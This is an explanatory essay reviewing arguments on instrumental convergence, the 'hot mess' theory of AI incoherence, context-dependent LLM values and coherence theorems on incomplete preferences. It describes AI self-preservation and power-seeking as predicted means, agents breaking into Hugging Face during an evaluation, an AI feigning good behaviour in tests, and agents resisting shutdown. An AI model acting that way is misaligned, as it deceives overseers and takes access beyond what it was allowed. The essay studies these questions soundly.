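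Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that broad training also makes monstrous goals less likely. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and said that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. Its answer shows that it could identify the moral objection, but is weaker evidence of what such a system would do if it were running the research. An externalist would say that a system can recognise an objection without caring about it.

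Training can also produce goals that nobody intended. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He argues that such mistakes become rarer and less extreme as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments, and that no known example comes close to a goal that would lead to catastrophe. His argument concerns how likely various goals are, so the orthogonality thesis neither supports nor refutes it.

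### Why different goals need the same means

Agents with different final goals may still use many of the same means, as Omohundro expected of self-improving systems. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list is self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second item, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

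An agent with a goal for next year is usually more likely to achieve that goal if the agent is still running then. It can therefore have a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its life or fear death. That reason disappears if another system will do the job equally well, and a program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy.

Resources are useful because, as Omohundro argued, every activity uses them. Even a modest goal can create a use for more. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent keeps going as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant resources to build computers and defences for that planet.

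Effort and competition limit how much agents gain from seeking resources. An agent that can't easily gather or use resources may do better to leave them alone, and one that arrives late may find that rivals have already taken what it could reach.

Two AI systems that need the same electricity for different projects have a reason to fight over it, so wanting the same means doesn't make agents allies. An AI can also behave well without sharing human ends. Bostrom describes an agent that cooperates with people because cooperation helps it calculate digits of pi. It would stop cooperating at once if it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity.

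### Having something and pursuing it

Most people would find a billion dollars useful, but few organise their lives around getting it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses an example like this to separate the two claims in the instrumental convergence thesis, that certain things would be useful to most agents and that those agents would pursue them. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on how useful it would be, but also on the time and resources the attempt would take, the chance of failure and the alternatives. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat its own purpose by stopping to develop advanced technology.

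Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support a prediction of catastrophe, the argument must show that many agents would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity, which is a stronger claim than that they would all find some power useful.

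Gallow tests the thesis mathematically with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. He gives every way the world could turn out a random number representing how much Sia wants it. He draws the numbers independently, with the same average for every outcome, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

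If Sia makes a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either one. It makes no difference whether one of them keeps her running and the other shuts her down. With three or more acts, her choice is biased towards acts with more predictable results. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of possible expected utilities for an act A is proportional to

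‖P_A‖ = √(sum of P_A(W)² over all outcomes W)

where P_A(W) is the probability that A leads to outcome W. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, an act with two equally likely outcomes scores about 0.71, and an act with four scores 0.5. Averaging over several outcomes pulls an act's expected utility towards the middle, so the certain act is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. Sia chooses it about 38% of the time, compared with 33% for the act with two outcomes and 29% for the act with four.

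This bias doesn't clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list. For instance, Sia may not know what she would choose after improving her own mind, so improving it could leave more to chance. Gallow also finds that when decisions come in stages, Sia is biased towards keeping her desires unchanged and towards acts that leave her more choices later. He regards these biases as grains of truth in the thesis, but thinks they at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

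Sia's desires are much less orderly than those of an agent with a recognisable goal. She might love a world with a billion paperclips and hate one with a billion and one. An agent that wants paperclips values similar outcomes similarly, and tends to do better when it has more metal. Defenders of the convergence thesis can reasonably say they had this second kind of agent in mind. In an online reply to critics, Gallow agrees that his probability distribution over desires is the right thing to object to, and asks which distribution they would use instead. Answering him requires an account of which goals agents are likely to have, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't supply one.

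### Counting options

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning rewards to an agent's possible situations favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in any one of three states there. If four different rewards are shuffled among these four final states, the highest lands in the room in three-quarters of the shuffles. In those cases, an agent that cares only about where it ends up avoids shutdown.

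Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one divides the possibilities into states. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, the highest reward lands in Dreamland in 75% of the shuffles. Most agents would then choose to stay in Dreamland forever, and developers would have an easy way to make them harmless. A sensible agent would probably regard all nine states as much the same, and once similar states have similar values, the number of states no longer determines what most agents will do. Shuffling rewards at random also doesn't describe how training gives an agent its goals.

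*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* similarly argues that although the world determines which plans would work and what each would require, which one an agent adopts depends on how it comes up with plans and chooses among them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what it means to "promote" a goal. It considers two kinds of answer from the philosophical literature, one based on probability, and argues that neither supports the more alarming versions of the thesis.

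### Whether the thesis predicts anything

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026), an essay published in October by a self-described non-expert, goes further and argues that writers have defined instrumental convergence too vaguely for it to yield real predictions, perhaps beyond repair. It also argues that even on the best reading, the thesis describes AI behavior poorly. The essay compares the thesis to other sweeping predictions that people made before they had data, few of which came true. Arepo nevertheless finds that many people concerned with AI safety still rely on it to predict that AI will take over.

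Critics are right that phrases like "a wide range of final goals" are vague, though Gallow has given the idea a precise form, and so have Turner and colleagues. But the results they proved are much weaker than the prediction most people take from the thesis.

Defenders can also point out that the same reasoning works well outside AI. Companies that sell different products all like to have cash in reserve, and chess players with different styles all try to keep their pieces mobile. Defenders can add that today's systems may be too weak to show the full pattern. That may be true, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because poor predictions about current systems then cannot count against it.

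Arepo also criticises how people have used the thesis to interpret an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. If the agents sought access or information as a means to something else, such as a better score, the attack would fit the thesis. But the agents were all in the same evaluation, so the attack is little evidence that agents with different ends would seek the same means. A better test would give agents very different goals and the same opportunity to gain resources, and measure how many take it when doing so has a downside.

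## The view that capability brings neither

The arguments so far assume that a capable agent pursues its goals efficiently, and they differ on what those goals will be. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, questioned that assumption in a 2023 essay. He proposed that agents generally behave less coherently as they become more intelligent, which he called the hot mess theory. People, for example, are more intelligent than other animals, yet they pursue conflicting aims, change their minds and sabotage their own plans.

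Sohl-Dickstein argues that the more complex a system becomes, the harder it is to make everything it does serve one goal. A thermostat has few ways to work against itself because it can only switch the heating on or off, while a person can turn up the heating and then open a window. Omohundro and Yudkowsky expect a capable agent to find and remove inconsistencies that hinder its goals. Even if it does, it may acquire new ones as it takes on new kinds of work.

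### Ranking animals, people, institutions and machines

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying a small group of scientists he knew. As Hägele and colleagues describe the survey, four people drew up a combined list of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranking coherence considered how well a single fixed utility function would explain each entry's behavior, how consistent its goals were, and how far it avoided undermining itself. Nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis, and everyone started from a randomly ordered list.

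Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, the more intelligent one group considered an entry, the less coherent the other group tended to consider it.

This is evidence about people's impressions. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question covered several things. For example, someone with a job, children and hobbies has goals that no simple formula captures, but may not be undermining any of them. Raters may also have found simple creatures coherent because their behavior is easy to describe. An institution can become well known by being clever or by being well focused, so few famous ones are neither. The two qualities could therefore look opposed on the list of institutions even if they are unrelated among institutions in general.

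Incoherence also wouldn't necessarily make an agent weak. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. By that rule, an agent with a capability of 100 that wastes half of it is more than five times as effective as one with a capability of 10 that wastes a tenth.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

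Hägele and colleagues, whose team includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements of language models' mistakes. They gave each model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias comes from mistakes that repeat, and variance from answers that change between attempts. If a model answers a multiple-choice question 30 times and picks the same wrong option every time, all its error is bias. If it keeps switching between options, some of its error is variance. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

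Error incoherence = (sum of variances) / (sum of errors)

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means none of its error is systematic.

The error incoherence score does not measure how large the error is. A model with a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 has a total error of 0.40 and scores 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. A model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04 has a total error of 0.05 but scores 0.80, even though its bias and variance are both lower.

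Two equally accurate models can also get very different scores. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. The first has a 10% chance of choosing the same wrong option each time it answers a question. If error is the squared distance from the correct answer, each question has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.18, for a score of 0.90. The second model always answers nine questions in ten correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth, so its variance is zero and it scores 0. For their main results, Hägele and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but squared distances gave similar results.

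Bias exists only relative to a target, so the study mostly used tasks with a known right answer:

- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, the general knowledge test.
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check each repair.
- Model-Written Evals, a set of questions about matters such as whether a model would accept disconnection or a change to its training objective. The safe answer counts as correct.
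- An artificial optimisation problem, for which the researchers trained their own small networks.

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. They assumed that the answer keys contained no mistakes. A wrong key would make a good model look biased, because the model would give the correct answer every time and be marked wrong.

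### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues found that error incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer, and that it also rose with the number of actions agents took on SWE-bench. On GPQA, the relationship between reasoning length and incoherence was nearly identical for every size of Qwen3, although the larger models gave more correct answers. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

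Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median for that question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error incoherence. The same was true of SWE-bench attempts with more actions.

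This comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. One critic suggested that, for some questions, a short argument may make only one answer plausible, while a long argument can make several plausible. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. A model may also reason for longer on attempts where it has already gone wrong.

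Another experiment in the study supports this doubt. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, allowing them to reason for longer, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length itself made mistakes less consistent, larger budgets should have increased incoherence. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models notice and correct their errors. Long reasoning on a given attempt may therefore be mostly a sign that the model is having difficulty with the problem.

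Combining attempts also reduces variance. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works well for exam questions, but an agent can't average 32 attempts at an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### Larger models give mixed results

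Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on groups of MMLU questions. On easy questions, the larger models' errors were less incoherent. On the hardest, error incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Both bias and variance fell as the models grew, but on hard questions variance fell more slowly and so made up a larger share of the remaining error. Incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also rose in Google's Gemma3 models, but not in Meta's Llama3 models.

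The clearest rise came from the artificial problem. The researchers trained networks of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Each network then had to descend on its own from new starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

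*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online soon after the study, argues that the smaller networks missed the target because they lacked the skill to reach it, not because they had a different aim, so their bias reveals little about how an AI with bad goals would behave. The critique also points out that error incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions given to Gemma3, and argues that most experiments on size showed no change or an improvement.

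One of the study's authors replied that greater intelligence went with more incoherent errors in two of the three settings, the survey and the artificial problem. But the survey recorded opinions and the artificial problem used tiny networks, so the mixed results from real language models deserve more weight. Those results give no good reason to expect size alone to make models' mistakes more or less consistent.

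### Whether error incoherence is incoherence

The critique's main objection is that the study gave "incoherence" a technical meaning and then drew conclusions that depend on the ordinary one. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1 for incoherence, though it is rarely wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent.

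The researchers accepted part of this. One of them replied below the critique that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. He or she also named two kinds of coherence that the study had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. Hägele and colleagues used the term "incoherence" in the abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper for 2026, but changed it to "error-incoherence" in the later version of the paper. In their revised blog post, they call the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence "inconsistent" and describe their results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where the original post called them evidence.

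The researchers still defend the broader conclusion. They expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They argue partly that a language model produces text one step at a time, and nothing in that process makes the steps add up to the pursuit of a goal unless training does. They also note that systems that optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. The critique objects that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and developers build those anyway. One of the researchers agreed and said this was the point, because developers have to work for every useful property, including the ability to pursue a goal reliably.

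However, a comment below the critique points out that companies want agents that can stay on course through long projects, and often measure progress by the length of the tasks that agents can finish. The study's author responded that this effort reduces errors overall and doesn't especially target either bias or variance. That is a fair defence of the measurements, but if errors on long tasks become rare enough, the mix of bias and variance in them will matter much less for how the agent usually behaves.

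The two sides also disagree about AI systems that hide their aims. According to the critique, the study assumes away an AI that behaves well in tests so that it can pursue a different goal later. The author replied that such an AI would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. That classification is correct, but a test can't measure this bias if the AI gives the safe answer throughout, because there is no error to analyze.

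### What mistakes reveal about values

Error incoherence measures something different from the coherence that decision theorists study. Suppose the correct ranking of the ornament buyer's boxes is 1, 2, 3. Her preferences are circular, but her only error is in comparing boxes 1 and 3, and she makes it every time, so her error incoherence is 0. A chess player who always wants to win but blunders differently each game may score close to 1. To find circular preferences, a researcher has to compare a model's answers to different questions, as Ajayi and colleagues did.

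Bias doesn't reliably indicate bad values either. A model that always misremembers a date is biased, and so is one that always chooses to avoid being switched off. On science questions, most repeated mistakes presumably come from ignorance. The questions about being switched off are closer to values, and there too Hägele and colleagues found that error incoherence generally rose with longer reasoning, though results on some sets of questions were noisy. This suggests that a model can lack a settled answer even to a question about its own survival.

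The measure also can't show whether different models have similar values. Two models that always give opposite wrong answers would both score 0.

Even if the trends continue, capable systems could still pursue bad goals consistently. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. For example, a developer who rewards a sales agent for signed contracts may get an agent that misleads customers. More capability could nearly eliminate the first gap and the variance while leaving the second gap unchanged. The researchers therefore regard badly chosen training objectives as a relatively more important danger.

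### One model, many characters

The way language models work is a separate reason to doubt that capability gives a model one orderly set of values. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a model to an improvising actor who has not settled on a part. It uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A model asked to think of an object for the user to guess doesn't normally choose one, and instead gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well.

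Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the character a model plays. As a conversation goes on, fewer characters fit it, but several remain possible at any point, and they may want different things. The characters can appear to have preferences, but on this account the model that produces them has none. Greater capability might then give a model a wider and more convincing range of characters without making their preferences more alike.

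Marks and colleagues give an example of how easily the character can change. They asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. They consider it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal, and think the model probably took it from familiar stories about AI.

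However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models. A model that reasons privately can write down an object at the start of the game and stick to it. Post-training also makes one character far more likely than the rest. The many-characters view applies less well to an assistant if its character stays much the same across tasks.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tests how far instructions can move that character. The researchers gave models conflicts between two values and assigned them a persona that favoured one value, a persona that favoured the other, or no persona. In seven models, the personas moved the answers in the expected direction, or at least never in the opposite one, for all ten values studied. In three others, this held for nine of the ten. A base model from the Qwen2.5 family already varied its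 values with the context, so the ability to do this probably comes from pretraining.

It isn't surprising that a model plays a part when told to, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) changed only the model's task. The study used more than 1.2 million choices from five models, which answered the same questions either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Some questions asked which of two countries had better "vibes" or a more interesting culture, and others asked which was more democratic or had a higher life expectancy.

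For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of contexts and found that country preferences changed significantly in 37% of the comparisons. Even on the two factual questions, they changed in 31%. The preferences of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed in 15 of its 60 comparisons, and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed in 33. Trhlik and colleagues think sensitivity to context may increase with capability, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

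They also had the models choose between 50 outcomes and fitted utilities to the choices. The models ranked broad categories of outcome in much the same order in every context, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, if a model treated one life in one region as worth two in another, a shift of that size could make it worth about five.

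Such shifts don't prove that a model lacks values. A person might recommend different countries in a lively travel script and a sober news report without changing their opinions. That explanation works less well for trade-offs between lives, where a change of format seems a poor reason to change the answer. Either way, a utility function measured in one context may poorly predict a model's choices in another.

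The evidence is less favourable to the claim that capable models need not be alike. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey. Individual answers could be erratic. When asked five times to choose an emoji to match a message, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers for more than half of the messages, even with randomness set low. But when the researchers mapped each model's answers onto ten basic values, advanced models clustered in a much smaller region than people did, while smaller open models were more scattered.

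A model's answers can therefore vary between attempts while its average stays close to other models' averages. Zhang and colleagues attribute this clustering to current alignment practices, which train models to be stable and controllable tools. If they are right, developers who trained for different values could produce equally capable models that disagree.

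## Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Omohundro and Yudkowsky predict that capable agents will act as if they maximised expected utility, because agents that don't will needlessly give up things they want. For years, writers on AI safety appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to make dominated choices. A dominated choice leaves the agent worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem supports the prediction. He checked the theorems these writers cited and found that none shows that such agents are liable to make dominated choices.

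### What the theorems assume

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms about preferences with utility functions. An agent whose preferences violate one of the axioms has no utility function of the required kind, but it doesn't necessarily lose anything. Dutch books do involve a guaranteed loss, but they apply to an agent's beliefs, and an agent with consistent probabilities can still have circular preferences. Wald's theorem concerns dominated rules, but it starts from a numerical loss for every act in every state of the world, so it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

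Omohundro argued from vulnerabilities rather than axioms, and Thornley objects that he overlooked completeness. After ruling out cycles, Omohundro treated the remaining preferences as a full ranking, but an agent can also avoid cycles by having no preference between many of the options.

Completeness was controversial long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, in a passage quoted in *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024). He thought it described real people badly and was hard to accept even as an ideal.

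Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that completeness is easy to defend, because if an agent has no preference between two goods, a dealer can swap them in whichever direction helps set up a money pump, and the agent won't object. He argued that this, combined with Wald's theorem, gives a coherence theorem of the kind Thornley said didn't exist. The dispute therefore depends on whether the dealer's plan would work.

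### Gaps in an agent's preferences

An agent forced to choose will always pick something, so its choice alone doesn't show whether its preferences are complete. Thornley tests for completeness by slightly improving one of the options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. Now suppose a woman prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor her long-lost wedding album to the other. If she still has no preference when the egg comes with an extra dollar, she isn't indifferent. She has what philosophers call a preferential gap, which means her preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because the egg with the dollar would need a higher number than the egg alone, while both would need the same number as the album.

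A dealer might try to exploit the gap. The woman owns the egg, and the dealer offers her the album for it. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may accept. The dealer then offers her the egg back for the album and a dollar. She still has no preference when a dollar is added to the album, so she may accept that too. She now has the egg again and is a dollar poorer.

An agent with circular preferences wants to make every trade in a money pump, but this woman's preferences don't require her to make either trade. She might stop after the first, in which case the dealer has swapped an album for an egg and made no profit. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) and considers it a poor way to exploit anyone.

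### A rule that blocks the loss

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. The woman turned down the egg when she took the album. She considers the egg minus a dollar worse than the egg, so under this rule she must refuse the second trade. She keeps the album, which she doesn't consider worse than the egg.

The rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own choices. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If both were worse than X, she would have foreseen this and taken X. If only Y is worse than X, the rule requires her to choose Z, which would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But she prefers X to Y, so by transitivity she would then also prefer X to Z, which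 contradicts the assumption that only Y is worse than X.

To follow the rule, the woman needs a record of what she has turned down, although she can delete any entry that is worse than another. The pump could still work on an AI agent that loses its records between sessions, or that runs as several copies that don't share them.

The rule also makes her choices depend on the past. Suppose a second woman has the same preferences but has owned the album all along. She may pay a dollar to exchange it for the egg, while the first woman must refuse the same offer. Gustafsson objects that the egg the first woman gave up is a sunk cost, and that only the options still available should guide her. Someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive makes a mistake of this kind. But the filmgoer stays despite preferring to leave, whereas the first woman can refuse the offer without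 acting against any preference.

Philosophers have also defended incomplete preferences outside the debate about AI. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley starts from a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari, and argues that an agent that cannot compare the two can still choose rationally over time.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, complains that an agent falls for the usual money pump only if it treats each choice as its last. Gustafsson's main argument for completeness avoids this problem, because it applies to agents that look ahead. In terms of the egg and the album, the dealer has four offers and leaves as soon as the woman accepts one:

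1. Pay one dollar and keep the egg.
2. Pay two dollars and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay one dollar.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. But she works backwards from the last offer, where she has no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar, so she might end up with either. At offer 3, she can have the album for nothing. Refusing it risks leaving her with the album minus a dollar and can't lead to anything she prefers to the album, so a cautious agent accepts. She therefore sees offer 2 as a choice between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and again she might take either. At offer 1, refusing risks leaving her with the egg minus two dollars and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus one dollar, so she pays the dollar.

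This reasoning works only if she ignores what she has already refused. Under Thornley's rule, if she turned down the album when it was free, she will not then pay a dollar for it, so refusing offer 3 leaves her with the egg. She also will not pay two dollars after refusing to pay one. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to either the egg or the album at no cost, so she has no reason to pay.

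A theorem by the economist Peter Hammond connects completeness with avoiding loss. It covers every possible decision tree, meaning a series of choices and chance events. If an agent's behavior throughout these trees can be explained as avoiding predictable regret, its preferences must be complete and transitive and satisfy independence. But Hammond treats what remains of a tree as a tree in its own right, which excludes rules that refer to options the agent has already passed.

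Gustafsson also differs from Omohundro and Yudkowsky in asking what rationality requires. He assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into an irrational choice in some possible situation, however unlikely. He says he is not trying to show that such preferences have bad effects. But a prediction about AI depends on those effects, because losses are supposed to make agents or their developers change. Even if Gustafsson is right that a rational agent would ignore the past, an agent that loses nothing by taking it into account has little incentive to stop.

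### Petersen's general result

A few trades with an egg don't show that incomplete preferences are safe in general. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves a much broader result for a rule similar to Thornley's. At each step, the agent finds the plans that its preferences allow, then rules out any plan that was worse than another of these plans when the agent had more options. It may follow any plan that remains. Its preferences don't have to be complete or even transitive, but they can't contain a loop that includes a strict preference. For example, if the agent finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it can't prefer C to A.

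Petersen shows that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This holds whether the agent makes a new plan at every step or works backwards from predictions of its own later choices, and it also holds when chance affects the outcome. For the agent that keeps replanning, Petersen has to assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, but an agent with complete preferences would need the same assumption.

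Following the rule might still gradually close the gaps. Suppose the woman turns down the egg with an extra dollar and takes the album, and someone later offers her the plain egg for it. The rule requires her to refuse, just as she would if she preferred the album. Petersen calls this effect trammelling, and argues that it doesn't occur if the agent knew about the possible offers from the start, since it could then have chosen any acceptable plan. Unexpected offers can close some gaps, but the agent can always choose freely among options it can't compare with one another, as long as none is worse than another option it has come across.

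Petersen also proves a limit on how many gaps can close, but the proof assumes that an agent that can compare A with B and B with C can also compare A with C. This may not be true of the woman. If a million dollars would make her choose the egg, she can compare the egg with the egg plus a million, and the egg plus a million with the album, but not the egg with the album.

Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected that an agent following this rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replied that whether an agent's preferences are incomplete depends on which options it could have chosen, not on which one it did choose. He imagines a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will eat, even though it never preferred the hay to the water.

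Some complete ranking will always fit a single run, so one run can't show whether an agent's preferences are complete, but many fresh starts could. Suppose 100 copies of an agent choose between the egg and the album, and 50 choose each. Adding a dollar to the egg leaves the split unchanged, even though all 100 would take the egg with the dollar over the egg without it. No single utility function predicts this pattern, but it would appear if each copy picked a utility function at random and stuck to it. Wentworth's description can therefore be right about every copy even if the agent as a whole has no single utility function.

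The distinction matters for Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist being shut down. Wentworth worries that an agent might happen to choose a plan in which nobody presses its off switch, and then stop people from pressing it. The fact that the agent could have chosen a different plan would do little to reduce the danger.

### The committee argument

Wentworth once thought that incomplete preferences were harmless but changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps can do better by its own standards if it fills them. They compare it to a committee in which each member has a utility function and can veto any trade. Their example is the two of them choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

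| Member | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lorell | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Wentworth and Lorell get a few chances to swap their pizza for a randomly chosen one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom even when they could have reached pepperoni by accepting anchovy first.

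The solution is a contract under which each gives up a veto with some probability. They set the two probabilities so that their chance of getting anchovy doesn't change. Suppose that without the contract they would get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. If the contract moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another ten from anchovy to pepperoni, the figures become 20%, 30% and 50%. Lorell's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1, and Wentworth's from 2.1 to 2.2. They can gain this way whenever the committee prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with such gaps are unstable, because the agent has an incentive to commit itself to a more complete set.

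Thornley replied below the essay that the committee loses out only because it vetoes swaps without looking ahead. A committee that looks ahead will see that swapping mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni leaves both members better off, and will make both swaps without a contract. A committee that doesn't foresee the second swap may miss out, but it won't know what it has missed and will have no reason to change.

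Wentworth answered that an agent may think ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley responded by treating the uncertain offer as a lottery. Suppose that after swapping to anchovy, the committee has a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni, and would accept it with probability p. Taking anchovy is then equivalent to a lottery with a p/2 chance of pepperoni and anchovy otherwise. The committee can compare this lottery with mushroom and take whichever it prefers, or either if it has no preference. Petersen's results for decisions involving chance support Thornley, at least for an agent that can compare whole plans in advance. That may be hard for an agent facing thousands of possible offers.

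The committee argument works better when someone else sets the agent's preferences. A developer or a training process might look at results over many trades while the agent itself considers only the trade in front of it. Filling a gap can then help, but only if some offers are more likely than others. In an example of Thornley's, a short-sighted agent chooses between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would bring a later offer of something better than A, so choosing A is a mistake. The other half of the time, choosing A would bring an offer of something better than B, so choosing B is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of a mistake is

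0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. If the first situation arises 60% of the time, always choosing B reduces the chance to 0.4. Teaching the agent to look ahead could reduce it to zero.

If the second situation were more common, the same training would teach the agent to always choose A. Two agents that start with the same gap could therefore fill it in opposite ways.

The contract also depends on conditions that may not hold. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that members who disagree about which offers are likely may be unable to agree on terms. A reader added that the argument works only if trades are reversible and come up repeatedly. For example, if two people would each refuse to die to save the other, no later trade can compensate the one who dies.

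### Whether everything maximises something

Thornley argues that a capable agent need not maximise expected utility. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had raised the opposite problem in 2018, that every agent can be said to maximise some utility function, so the prediction rules nothing out. His example is a robot that only twitches. If a utility function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which the robot makes exactly those twitches, and 0 to every other history, then the robot maximises utility perfectly, though it has no goal in any ordinary sense and no use for money or power. A utility function can be constructed in the same way for any behaviour.

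The agent in Omohundro's money pump wasted its money if it cares only about what it owns at the end, but not if it values trading for its own sake. Whether its behavior was inconsistent therefore depends on what its preferences are about, which the expected utility theorems don't specify.

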